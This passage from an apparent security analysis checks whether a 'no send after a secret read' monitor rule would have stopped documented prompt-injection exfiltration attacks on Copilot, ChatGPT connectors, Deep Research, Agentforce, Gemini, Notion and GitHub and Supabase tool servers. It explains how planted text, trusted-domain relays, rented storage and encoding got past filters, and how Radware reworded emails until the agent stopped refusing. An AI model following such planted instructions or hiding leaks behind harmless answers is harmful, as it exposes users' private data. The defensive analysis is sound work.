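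The researchers reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, new problems surfaced in May, and the full repair took five months. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed on 11 June.

The flaw is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with two severity scores (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both scores are based on a simple attack that needs no action from the user and has a high impact on confidentiality. Microsoft's is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and some damage to the integrity of data.

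There is no known victim. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had dealt with the issue before it affected customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Outsiders can't easily check this, because on a customer's network the theft would have looked like ordinary traffic to Teams.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data exfiltration from a production system. That seems too strong, since Rehberger had already extracted conversation data from Bing Chat and Bard in 2023. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to direct the assistant to the malicious material or the attacker could take only a restricted kind of data, while EchoLeak had neither limit.

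### What a monitor would have recorded

| Layer | What a monitor there could record | Effect of the base rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call layer | A retrieval, which is a secret read, and then an answer | None, because the trace contains no send |
| Response layer | An answer that contains a remote image, plus the retrieval if the search software reports it | Blocks the image if such an answer counts as a send |
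| Network layer | A request from the employee's browser to Microsoft Teams | None, unless requests to Teams count as sends |

The rule would have *missed* this leak if it were enforced at the tool-call layer. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so there was no sending tool to guard.

At the response layer, the verdict for EchoLeak is *stopped only by relabelling*. The planted text sits in the victim's mailbox, and reading the mailbox counts as reading a secret, so every version of the attack triggers the ban on sending, even if the attacker wants only the chat history. This result is sounder than the one for Bard, where the rule would have worked only because the planted text happened to come through a source labelled private.

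But the relabelling has to cover every outside image. Microsoft had already tried to remove these images from Copilot's answers, and its filter failed because it didn't recognise every way of writing one. A monitor that searched the answer's text for images could fail in the same way. It would be more reliable if it acted after the chat software had identified the images to display, however the model wrote them, but before the software loaded them.

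The monitor also can't exempt requests to the company's own addresses, even though they don't look like leaks and employees may want to see a chart from an internal website. EchoLeak's image address pointed to Teams, so a rule with this exemption would have let it through. Microsoft's content security policy amounted to the same exemption. The list of allowed addresses that Ravia prints has nearly thirty distinct entries, and several of them cover every address under a domain. To confirm that the list is safe, someone would have to know every service behind those addresses and whether any of them forwards requests.

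Enforcing the rule at the network layer would work even less well. The request that reaches the attacker starts from Microsoft's servers, so a filter on the company's network handles only the browser's request to Teams. Even if Copilot notified the filter that it had read a secret, the filter could apply the base rule only by cutting the employee off from Teams, which few companies would accept.

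### ChatGPT's connectors and the rented server

OpenAI's connectors let ChatGPT search a user's accounts with other services, such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. *AgentFlayer*, published by the security company Zenity in August 2025, describes an attack on these connectors. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary, unaware that the document contains instructions in tiny white type. Instead of summarizing it, ChatGPT searches the user's Google Drive for API keys. It then answers with an image whose address contains the keys, and the user's browser requests the image.

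Zenity's first attempt failed because OpenAI's address check rejected the image, which came from a service for testing web requests. The researchers then stored a real picture in Azure Blob Storage, a file-hosting service that Microsoft rents to anyone, and the check accepted its address. Azure can log each request for a stored file, including any extra text in the address, so the keys appeared in the researchers' log.

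This differs from the Teams relay in EchoLeak, where the image's address contained the attacker's address, which a filter might look for. Zenity's image needed no second address because the attacker was already a customer of the trusted server. A domain on a list of safe addresses may therefore have a trustworthy owner who rents space on it to an attacker.

Zenity calls the attack zero-click. The term fits because uploading a file for a summary is ordinary use of the assistant, although the victim has to do more than in EchoLeak, where the attacker's email arrives without any action by the victim. Zenity suggests that a malicious insider could plant text in many of a company's documents and wait for a colleague to upload one.

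The trace has a clear secret read, since the Drive search is a tool call of its own. It has no send at the tool-call layer, so the verdict there is *missed*. At the response layer it is *stopped only by relabelling*, provided that the monitor treats Azure like any other outside server. The user loses nothing, because a summary of a document doesn't require a remote image. (With the image blocked, the user still wouldn't have received the summary, because the planted text had replaced that task. The base rule can keep the keys private but can't restore the answer.)

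A monitor at the tool-call layer would also have recorded a search of the whole Drive, which was odd because the user had asked about one uploaded file. The base rule doesn't use this signal, because it permits every read.

### ForcedLeak and GeminiJack

Noma Security, an AI security company, reported two more attacks of this type in 2025. One, ForcedLeak, affected Agentforce, the agent product of the business software company Salesforce. Many Salesforce customers put a form on their website where potential buyers ("leads") can leave their details. The form's description field accepts 42,000 characters, enough for a long set of instructions.

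In Noma's report, reposted in full in *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), the attacker fills in the form and waits. An employee later asks the agent to check that lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent reads the planted text and queries the customer database for other leads' email addresses. It then adds an image to its answer, and the request for the image carries the addresses out. The image came from a domain that Salesforce still trusted after it had expired and Noma had bought it for $5.

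Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Its severity was 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce recovered the domain. According to the news site Salesforce Ben, the company began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on 8 September. Like the fixes for the chat assistants, this one applies regardless of what the agent has read.

GeminiJack affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, quotes Noma's description of the attack. The attacker shares a document with an employee, or sends an email or a calendar invitation. When the employee later searches for something routine, such as budget plans, the assistant retrieves the attacker's document. It then follows the planted text, searches the employee's mail, calendar and documents for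 sensitive terms, and puts the results into the address of an image on the attacker's server. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, the employee still gets the information they asked for.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate. Press accounts disagree on whether Noma reported the flaw in May or June 2025, perhaps because Paganini gives the date as 05/06/25, which can be read as May 6 or June 5. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* says Google had fixed the flaw by November and hasn't disclosed technical details of the fix.

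Paganini's claim that a single GeminiJack injection could take years of emails and entire document collections is open to doubt. In Noma's description, the data leaves in a single image request, and many web servers reject addresses longer than several thousand characters. That is enough space for passwords or a summary of a merger, but far too little for an archive. An attacker who wanted more would need many images or many searches.

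Both attacks are *missed* at the tool-call layer and *stopped only by relabelling* at the response layer. In ForcedLeak, the monitor would also have had to ignore Salesforce's list of trusted domains.

### When retrieval is the secret read

The attacks differ in how the private data reached the model, and this decides whether the order of events adds anything to the rule.

| Attack | How the private data entered the context | Where the browser sent its request |
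|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Retrieval, in the same step as the planted text, or earlier in the chat | A Microsoft Teams service, which relayed it |
| ChatGPT connectors | A separate search of Google Drive | Azure storage that the attacker could rent |
| ForcedLeak | A further query to the customer database | An expired domain that the researchers had bought |
| GeminiJack | Further searches through the assistant's retrieval system | The attacker's own server |

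The connector attack is the only one in which the model certainly made a separate tool call to read the secret. Noma's report on ForcedLeak lists the database query as a separate step but doesn't reproduce the agent's calls. In GeminiJack, the extra searches ran through the same system that retrieved the planted document, as SC Media explains, so a monitor might record several reads or one long retrieval.

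None of this changes the verdicts, because in all four attacks some secret read comes before the image. It does change what the rule permits on other days. Let q stand for a question, r for a retrieval of private data and a for an answer. If an assistant retrieves company material before every answer, its sessions look like this:

q, r, a, q, r, a

Every answer comes after a secret read, so the base rule forbids a remote image in any of them. That is a plain ban on remote images, as it was for chat assistants when the user's messages counted as secret reads. Suppose instead that the assistant searches private data only when the model calls a search tool. A session could then look like this:

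q, a, q, r, a

For an assistant like this, the base rule is milder than a ban, because it allows pictures until the assistant reads a secret. Someone who asks ChatGPT about famous bridges could see photographs of them until ChatGPT searched their Drive. This assumes that the user's own messages and uploads don't count as secret reads.

The monitor also needs a record of the retrieval. In some products, ordinary software runs the search before the model writes anything, so the model never makes a tool call. A monitor that watched only the model's calls would have an empty trace, and the ban on sending would never start. The simplest fix is for the search software to report every retrieval to the monitor as an event.

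Retrieval may also defeat the reverse rule, which forbids reading private data after untrusted text. In 2023, Bard had a version of this rule that stopped it from opening private files in the same turn that untrusted text arrived. A similar rule could have blocked the Drive search in Zenity's attack, because ChatGPT had already read the attacker's document. In EchoLeak, the email and the internal documents can arrive in the same retrieval, so there may be no later read to block.

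### The price of blocking the image

Copilot could still tell employees what it found, since only the parts of an answer that make the browser contact a server count as sends. Employees would lose little if outside images were blocked, because they want text when they ask about leave policy or next quarter's budget. Microsoft had intended to keep those images out of Copilot's answers anyway. Losing pictures from the company's own sites would matter more, but they would have to be blocked too because the relays make those addresses unsafe as well. An assistant that explains how to fill in a form may need to show the screenshot from the internal guide. Under the base rule, it would have to describe the screenshot or name the document instead.

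It is harder to decide whether links should count as sends. The researchers' first version of EchoLeak put the secret into a link and relied on the employee to click it. That version isn't zero-click, but people do click links in a trusted assistant's answers. If links counted as sends, the rule would stop this version too. It would also stop Copilot from linking to the documents it had just found, which is a large part of what people want from a search assistant, so many ordinary requests would be marked *task lost*. Leaving links unlabelled seems better, even though the rule would then miss leaks that need a click.

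ForcedLeak shows a drawback of the rule that is unrelated to images. The employee in the demonstration asked only for a draft, and saving a draft isn't a send. But the usual next step is to send it, which the base rule forbids once the agent has read the customer's record. If the employee had asked the agent to send the reply itself, the rule would have blocked both the theft and the reply. A company that bought the agent to follow up on leads would probably turn the rule off.

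An image ban also applies only to leaks sent by the browser, so it would not have stopped ShadowLeak, another 2025 attack, in which ChatGPT's agent sent the data itself.

### SearchLeak, a year later

The security company Varonis described another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *SearchLeak* (June 2026), a year after EchoLeak was disclosed. The attack uses a link to Copilot's genuine search page, with the attacker's instructions in the part of the address that normally holds the search terms. When the victim clicks the link, Copilot follows those instructions. It searches the victim's mailbox, takes the title of an email and writes it into an image address. In the demonstration, the title contained a security code of the kind services send to confirm a login.

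The image address pointed to a service that looks up pictures by their web address, run by Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing fetched the supposed picture from the attacker's server and in doing so sent the attacker the title. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical and has fixed it.

The same pattern still worked after the 2025 repairs. Copilot still read private mail and wrote an image into its answer, and a service at an approved address still passed the request on. The list of approved addresses that Ravia printed in 2025 already included Bing. The attack was harder because the victim now had to click once, though the link was to a real Microsoft site. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that the victim didn't have to type anything.

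SearchLeak also got around defences that distrust outside content, which many people would prefer to the base rule. Reddy and Gujral had proposed marking text from outsiders so that the model would treat it as information, not instructions. They also mention that Microsoft had begun to strip embedded images and some links from outside content. But SearchLeak's instructions arrived in the user's own search field and looked like the user's request. A system that trusted the user's words and distrusted retrieved emails would therefore have trusted the attacker's instructions. The base rule counts the mailbox search as a secret read no matter who wrote the instructions, so this trick doesn't help the attacker.

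As with EchoLeak, the verdicts are therefore *missed* at the tool-call layer and *stopped only by relabelling* at the response layer. An AI-generated summary from the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) mentions another Varonis finding, also involving a crafted link to Copilot, that Microsoft patched in August 2026. The summary doesn't establish the order of events, so it doesn't support a verdict.

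To stop SearchLeak at the response layer, a monitor would also have to check each part of the answer before the browser displayed it. Copilot displays its answer piece by piece while the model is still writing. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned dangerous code in the answer into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the image. A monitor that applied the base rule only to finished answers would fail in the same way.

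The rule does make this easy to avoid. Whether an image is allowed depends only on whether the session has already read a secret, and the monitor can check that before the model starts its answer. As soon as the mailbox search returns, the monitor can have the chat window stop loading remote images for the rest of the session. It then doesn't need to inspect the answer before the images load, or to recognise Bing as a relay.

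## Would it have stopped zero-click leaks sent by the agent itself?

In EchoLeak and similar attacks, the model wrote an image into its answer and the victim's browser sent the data. An agent that can open web pages can send the data itself while it is still working. Both the read and the send are then tool calls, so a monitor at that layer can detect them.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The user sets a topic, and the agent reads websites and documents for five to 30 minutes before delivering a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail and other accounts, so one report can draw on both private mail and the public web.

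Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a report from a security company, describes how an outsider could exploit this combination:

1. The attacker emails the victim a message that appears to be about a company restructuring. It contains instructions for the agent, which the attacker can hide in tiny or white type.
2. The victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's email and check every source that could say something about their process for new employees.
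3. The agent reads the mailbox. It finds the planted email and also a genuine message from the personnel department that contains an employee's full name and address.
4. The agent adds the name and address to a web address on the attacker's server and opens it.

The victim doesn't confirm anything and sees no sign of the leak. Radware needed several attempts to make the attack work. The agent refused a plain instruction to send the data, and refused again when the email presented it as the user's wish. It also flagged the attacker's web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Later versions of the email got the agent to open the page, but it sometimes left out the personal details. Radware claims a 100% success rate for the final version but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

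Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* reports that Radware also confirmed the attack no longer worked. The fix limited which addresses ChatGPT could open. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack that got around this limit, and OpenAI fixed that too on 16 December.

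As a trace, ShadowLeak is very short:

| Event | What the agent does | Ordinary label | Label that stops the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the mailbox, including the planted email | secret read | secret read |
| 2 | Opens the attacker's page, with the personal details in its address | none | send |
| 3 | Writes the report | none | none |

Event 2 is ordinarily labelled as a visit to a public page, so the base rule allows it and the data leaves. The rule blocks event 2 only if opening a page counts as a send, which makes the verdict at the tool-call layer *stopped only by relabelling*.

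With that label in place, the rule holds up well against the tricks that made the attack work. The planted email told the agent to keep trying if the page didn't open, but each retry would be another send, and the ban lasts for the rest of the session. The agent also encoded the personal details before adding them to the URL. Encoding could defeat a filter that looks for names and addresses, but the base rule applies regardless of what a call contains.

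A monitor that checks the agent's answers would have missed the leak, because the answer doesn't have to contain any trace of it. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the answer was the only useful place to watch. The victim's employer couldn't have caught the leak on its own network either, because the request went out from OpenAI's servers.

So OpenAI would have had to enforce the rule itself. Developers can run Deep Research from their own software, and according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, the output includes a list of the web searches and other calls behind the answer. A developer could check that list against the base rule, but only after any leak had happened.

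### Why opening a page has to count as a send

Labeling the opening of a web page as a "send" is unnatural because people open web pages to read them. Even OpenAI's guide calls the search and fetch actions of a connected tool server "read-only". The guide gives this as one reason that human review of each call adds little, and Deep Research doesn't support such reviews.

A page visit should carry both labels, *read-only* and *send*. It doesn't change anything on the server, but the server receives the requested address, and websites commonly log these addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that the leak can look to the agent like ordinary browsing, which is a good reason not to let the model assign the labels.

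Searches are a harder case because leaving them unlabelled is convenient but not safe in general. It would let an agent look things up after reading private mail. A query normally goes to the company that runs the search engine, and a thief gains nothing from it unless they can see it. An attack on Notion, a workspace product for documents and databases, shows the danger.

On 19 September 2025, a day after Notion released version 3.0 with AI agents, Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* described an attack by Abi Raghuram. The user asks the agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden text. The agent then reads the workspace's list of clients, including their names and what they pay each year, and joins the details into one string. It adds the string to a web address on an outside server and passes the address to its search tool as a query. The tool accepted web addresses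 as well as search terms, so the query sent the client list to the server. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak* credits the attack to CodeIntegrity and notes that the PDF looked like a customer feedback report.

The agent had to read the client list before it could put the details into a query. If web searches count as sends, the base rule blocks that query, so this leak is also *stopped only by relabelling*. The user still gets the PDF summary they asked for, because it doesn't require a web search.

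But the monitor has to check the call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Notion's search tool had a setting for where to search, and the attack set it to the web. A monitor that labelled tools by name alone would have to treat every search as a send, even one that stayed inside the workspace.

Willison suggested that Notion could stop accepting web addresses as queries. A query would then reach only the search provider, which would weaken the case for labelling searches as sends. But the provider isn't entitled to the client list either, and sometimes it is also the attacker. OpenAI warns that an untrusted tool server could return no results and ask the model to include customer data in its next query. A safe default is to count a search as a send unless the user would trust whoever receives the query with the secret.

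Notion's own controls are blunter. According to Notion, administrators can restrict which addresses agents can reach or turn web search off entirely. The base rule would in principle block less legitimate use than turning search off, just as it would have blocked less than banning the WebPilot plugin in 2023. The test agent in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) follows the same pattern as the WebPilot theft: a search that the user wanted brings in a malicious page, the agent reads the company's internal knowledge base, and a second search sends the data out. The rule blocks only the second search. In Notion this advantage would probably be small, because an agent working in a private workspace will usually have read something private before it searches the web.

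### When the secret is there from the start

ShadowLeak left no sign in what the user saw. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often a test agent leaks data without a visible sign. When a user mentions a web address, the agent's software fetches the page and adds its title, description and text to the model's context before the model does anything. Lan and colleagues planted text there telling the model to make a web request that included an API key from its context.

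The user's message was always a request to summarise the page. The researchers varied three other things:

- where the planted text was: the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link
- how the agent reached the page: directly or through a chain of redirects
- how the secret left: in one request or in four pieces

This gives 16 combinations, each run 30 times, for 480 runs in total. In 423 of them (88.1%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. Summed across combinations, this happened in 238 of 240 runs when the secret was to leave in one request, and in 185 of 240 when the model had to split it. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user was harmless. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

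The 88.1% is weak evidence about commercial products. Lan and colleagues used one small open model, qwen2.5:7b, gave it minimal instructions and put the secret in plain view, and they acknowledge that these choices favour the attacker. They suspect that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they didn't test any. I would put more weight on the 95%, because a model can make a web request without mentioning it in its answer. Anyone who judges an agent's safety by reading its answers will miss this kind of leak, however common it is.

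The researchers also tested instructions to the model as a defence, in a separate test of 30 runs per condition. With no defence, all 30 runs leaked. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced this to 20, and marking the web content as untrusted made no difference. With both measures, 17 runs still leaked. The base rule has an advantage here because ordinary software enforces it regardless of what the model does.

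Yet the base rule would have missed these leaks, even with web requests labelled as sends. The researchers put the API key in the context before the session began, so the trace contains no secret read and the ban on sending never starts. This is partly due to the experiment's design, but real agents can also start a session with private data in their context, such as saved notes about the user or a password in the developer's instructions.

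The remedy is to start Schneider's automaton in its second state, as if the agent had already read a secret. The model then can't make a web request at any point. The ban doesn't interfere with this task as long as the automatic fetch doesn't count as a send. It needn't count as one, because the user supplied the address before the model could write anything into it. An agent like Deep Research has to choose its own pages, so the same ban would stop it from starting its work.

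### Web first, mail second

Counting page visits as sends can also block the user's task when the agent doesn't have the secret from the start. The victim in ShadowLeak asked for research on their email and on every source that could help. An agent would naturally read the email and then go to the web, and the base rule would block the first page it tried to open. The full verdict on ShadowLeak is therefore *stopped only by relabelling*, with the mark *task lost*.

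Some of these tasks survive if the agent does things in a different order. Let w stand for a web search or page visit, m for reading mail and a for the answer. Here are two ways to do the same job:

- web first: w, w, m, m, a
- alternating: w, m, w, m, a

The web-first trace passes because it has no send after the first m. The alternating trace fails at its third event. A trace of this kind passes if and only if its last w comes before its first m.

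Suppose the user wants to know whether their company's process for new employees meets the legal requirements. The agent can look up the law on contracts, tax forms and safety training, then open the mailbox and compare. If the mailbox contains Radware's planted email, the agent can no longer open any web pages by the time it reads it, so the employee's name and address don't leak.

Now suppose the personnel department's email mentions a firm that checks applicants' backgrounds, and the user wants to know whether the firm is reputable. The agent can't look up the firm first, because it learns the name only from the email. Searching the web first works only when the user's request already contains everything the agent needs to choose its searches. The agent can sometimes get around this by collecting more than it needs, for example by reading about the ten largest background-check firms in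 advance, but only if there are few likely candidates.

Searching for the firm's name discloses something from a private email, so blocking the search is partly justified. Most users would accept that disclosure, but the rule makes no exception for it.

OpenAI gives developers much the same advice about order. When a task involves sensitive data, it suggests doing the public web research in one call to the model, then making a second call that can access the private data but not the web. If a single session had both tools and a monitor enforced the base rule, a malicious web page could make the agent open the mailbox early. The rule would then block the rest of the web research, so the attacker could spoil the report without stealing anything. Separate calls prevent this because the agent can't open the mailbox during the web research.

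Neither arrangement removes text planted on a web page, which can stay in the context or pass along with the research results. When the agent later reads the mail, that text could still make it put private data into an image URL in its answer. The web-first order therefore also needs the response-layer ban on remote images.

The guide also describes a task that is hard to reorder. A sales agent reads a potential customer's record from a company database, then searches the web for background on that customer's employer. One of the results contains planted text, and the agent's next search includes the customer's record. The guide says that this sends the record to the attacker's site, which is true only if the search tool contacts that site, as Notion's did. The base rule stops the theft, but it also blocks the first, legitimate search, because the agent has already read the record.

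If a salesperson lists the employers in the request, the agent can research all of them before it opens any records. If the names exist only in the database, someone has to extract them and start a new session containing only those names. That person thereby decides that the names may leave the company, a decision the base rule doesn't provide for.

OpenAI has since introduced a setting that its *Lockdown Mode* describes as an option for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. The setting limits browsing to cached content, which keeps live requests from leaving the company's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. It also disables Deep Research. The setting is stricter than the base rule because it applies whether or not ChatGPT has read anything private, and it gives some idea of what users give up when this channel is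 closed completely. Users can turn it off for a single chat, so a careful user could do the web research in one chat and the private work in another.

The use of cached pages suggests a less restrictive way to enforce the base rule. Reading a copy that the vendor already holds sends nothing to the website, so the monitor could count live visits as sends but not cached reads. After the first secret read, the agent could read only cached pages. It could still look up the background-check firm if the vendor had a copy of the firm's website, although the copy might be out of date.

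### When reading records and sending email is the job

For some agents, neither cached pages nor a better order would help. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents without writing code. When a customer's request arrives by email, the agent looks up the customer's earlier dealings with the firm, works out which consultant should handle the request and emails that consultant the details.

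Zenity Labs attacked a simplified replica it had built of McKinsey's agent. The replica could read a file that listed the representative for each account, retrieve customer records from Salesforce and send email. Any message to its inbox started it, so an attacker needed only the address, and no employee had to do anything.

| Step | A customer's request | The attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email arrives and starts the agent | An email arrives and starts the agent |
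| 2 | The agent reads the list of representatives and the customer's records | The agent reads customer records |
| 3 | The agent emails the request and the background to a representative | The agent emails the records to the attacker |

Zenity Labs received the whole list of representatives in one reply and dozens of customer records in another. Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft rated it critical and issued a fix on 24 April. Zenity's later tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a filter for planted text, and its researchers expect differently worded attacks to get past it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called Zenity's report sobering, even though the article's author is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports.

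The base rule applies however the attack is worded, and it needs no unusual labels here. Retrieving customer records is a secret read and sending email is a send, so the verdict is *stopped*. But handling the customer's request also involves reading records and then sending email, so the rule blocks that too. The verdict is therefore marked *task lost*, because handling these requests is the agent's entire service.

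Reordering the steps wouldn't help, because the agent has to read the list before it knows whom to email. It could satisfy the rule by forwarding each request to a shared staff address before opening any records. But the staff would then have to look up the customer and find the right colleague themselves, which is the work the company wanted the agent to do.

Even that reduced service depends on how the monitor labels the incoming email. If opening mail counts as reading a secret, as it ordinarily does, the ban starts as soon as the agent starts work, and the agent can never send anything. If the monitor treats messages to a public inbox as public, the agent can forward them, but the rule misses a smaller leak. Before stealing any records, Zenity Labs had emailed the agent and got back the names of its tools and data sources. The agent had that information from the start, so, as with the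 API key in *Silent Egress*, it may not have read any secret that would trigger the ban.

The theft and the legitimate service send email to different recipients. A monitor that counted only email to outsiders as a send would block the email to the attacker and allow the one to the representative. That rule would not help an agent that has to reply to customers, because the attacker can pose as one.

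## Would it have stopped private data being published through coding agents' tool servers?

An agent can leak data to a thief it never contacts, by posting the data somewhere the thief can read it. Coding agents can easily do this because much of their work is writing to code repositories, ticket systems and databases, some of which outsiders can read. Whether such a write counts as a send depends on who can read the destination, which is rarely clear from the tool's name.

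### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone on GitHub can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue. A programmer proposes a change to a project's files by opening a pull request, which displays the change so the owner can decide whether to accept it. GitHub's official tool server lets an agent do these things through the user's account, so the agent can also reach the user's private repositories.

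Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a theft that needs nothing more. Two researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up a demonstration account. It had a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal projects and details about the account's owner. The theft ran as follows:

1. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository. The issue asks for more information about the author in the README, the file that introduces a project.
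2. The user asks Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent goes through the issues and reads the planted one.
4. The agent reads the user's private repositories.
5. The agent writes what it found into a pull request in the public repository.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the information never reached the README, but everyone could see the pull request. The owner couldn't have prevented the leak by rejecting the change, because the text was already public.

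Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the user could have stopped the agent from reading the private repository or opening the pull request. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. The agent can then use the approved tool for any purpose, including reading a repository the user didn't have in mind.

Even a one-time approval is unsafe if it covers the tool but not the content sent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a small formal model in which a user approves a reply, and the approval permits the next send, whatever it contains. If the language model follows planted text before it sends the reply, it can use up the approval by sending private data, and the user's reply never goes out.

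The base rule applies whether or not the user is paying attention. Reading the private repositories is a secret read, and opening a public pull request counts as a send because it is a form of posting. The rule therefore blocks the pull request, and the verdict is *stopped*. The user loses nothing, because they had only asked about public issues, which requires neither a private read nor a send.

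This verdict assumes the monitor can distinguish public repositories from private ones. The same tools read both, so the monitor has to take the repository's name from the call and look up whether that repository is private. If it treated every repository read as a secret read, it would still stop the theft, but it would also block nearly all pull requests, because an agent has to read code before changing it.

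The monitor also has to act before the agent opens a pull request. To open one, the agent must first save the changed files to a branch, a separate line of work within the project. If that branch is in the public repository, anyone can read the files once they are saved, so the monitor must count saving them there as a send too.

The attacker gets no data but can still do some damage. If the user asks later in the session for a fix to one of the issues, the agent can't publish it.

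### Why every tool can be working properly

GitHub's server had no bug in this case, and each call did what its designers intended, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub alone can't fix the problem by patching the server. This makes the sequence a toxic flow rather than a poisoned-tool attack, in which the tool server itself supplies the malicious instructions.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the same danger a "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. He had worried that users would create this combination by connecting several tool servers, but GitHub's server provides all three parts on its own.

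A toxic flow is a sequence of steps that an agent could take using the abilities in the trifecta. Invariant Labs built an analyser that looks for possible toxic flows before an attacker exploits one. The security company Snyk (2025) uses "toxic flow analysis" to explain a later attack on the code editor Cursor through a malicious ticket. These analyses can warn a company about a dangerous set of tools, but GitHub's server is useful because it has all three parts of the trifecta. The base rule lets the agent keep its tools and blocks only the last step of the flow.

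The base rule also ignores where the agent's instructions came from. This helps in the GitHub case because the planted text looked like an ordinary request. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection attacks, classifies it as visible and on-topic, and Invariant Labs reports that many ready-made detectors fail to catch it. The rule would also block the pull request if the agent had put private material into it by mistake, with no attacker involved.

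### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposes a different rule, which limits an agent to one repository per session. Its Guardrails product can enforce this by treating a call that acts on a repository as a violation if it follows a call that acted on a repository with a different name or owner.

This rule requires no list of secrets. It compares the arguments of two calls, without asking whether either repository is private or what the agent read there. Write rᵢ for the owner and name of the repository in the i-th repository call. The rule then requires:

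rᵢ = rⱼ for every i < j

A session follows the rule if and only if every repository call uses the same repository as the first, so the monitor only has to remember that repository. Because equality is symmetric, the order of the calls affects which call the monitor blocks but not whether the session breaks the rule.

In the GitHub theft, the agent starts in the public repository, so the monitor blocks it from reading the private one. This happens one step before the base rule would act and keeps the user's salary out of the model's context. The agent can still fix an issue and open a pull request, which the base rule would have prevented. Invariant's rule is better for someone who works on one project at a time.

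But programming often involves more than one repository. To contribute to someone else's public project, a programmer usually edits their own copy, called a fork, and then opens a pull request in the original. The fork has a different owner from the original, so Invariant's rule blocks the pull request even though everything in the session is public. The rule also blocks an agent that reads a company's shared code library and then updates the company's app to match.

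The rule misses leaks that start outside GitHub. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitor that tracks who may read an agent's data, gives an example in which an agent fetches a ticket from an internal customer database and then files a public GitHub issue. The issue would leak the customer's details if it included them, even though the session involves only one repository. The base rule would block the issue because fetching the ticket counts as reading a secret.

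| Session | Base rule | One repository per session |
|---|---|---|
| The GitHub theft | Blocks the pull request | Blocks the private read |
| The agent reads a customer record and files a public issue | Blocks the issue | Allows it |
| The agent edits a public fork and opens a pull request in the original | Allows it | Blocks the pull request |
| The agent reads one private repository and edits another | Allows it if no outsider can read the second repository | Blocks the work on the second repository |

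Invariant's rule might let an agent leak some of the data taken in the GitHub theft. A call that lists all of a user's repositories needn't name any of them in its arguments. If the rule's list of repository actions omits such calls, the agent can fetch the names of the private repositories and publish them in the public one. Under the base rule, the monitor can inspect the call's result, find private repositories in it and label the call a secret read.

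### Credentials in a support ticket

Supabase hosts databases for software developers, and its tool server lets an agent query them. Researchers at General Analysis showed in 2025 how an outsider could use that access to steal credentials. Willison (2025) quotes their account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

In their scenario, a company keeps its support tickets in a database, and customers can read the messages in their own tickets. Another table holds integration tokens, which are keys to other services, and customers can't see it. The attack has five steps:

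1. The attacker, posing as a customer, writes planted text in a support ticket.
2. A developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the messages, including the planted one.
4. The agent reads the table of tokens.
5. The agent adds the tokens to the attacker's ticket as a new message.

The attacker then reads the tokens in their own ticket. Tansive, which makes a tool for controlling agents, says in *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* that the attacker could then delete the message.

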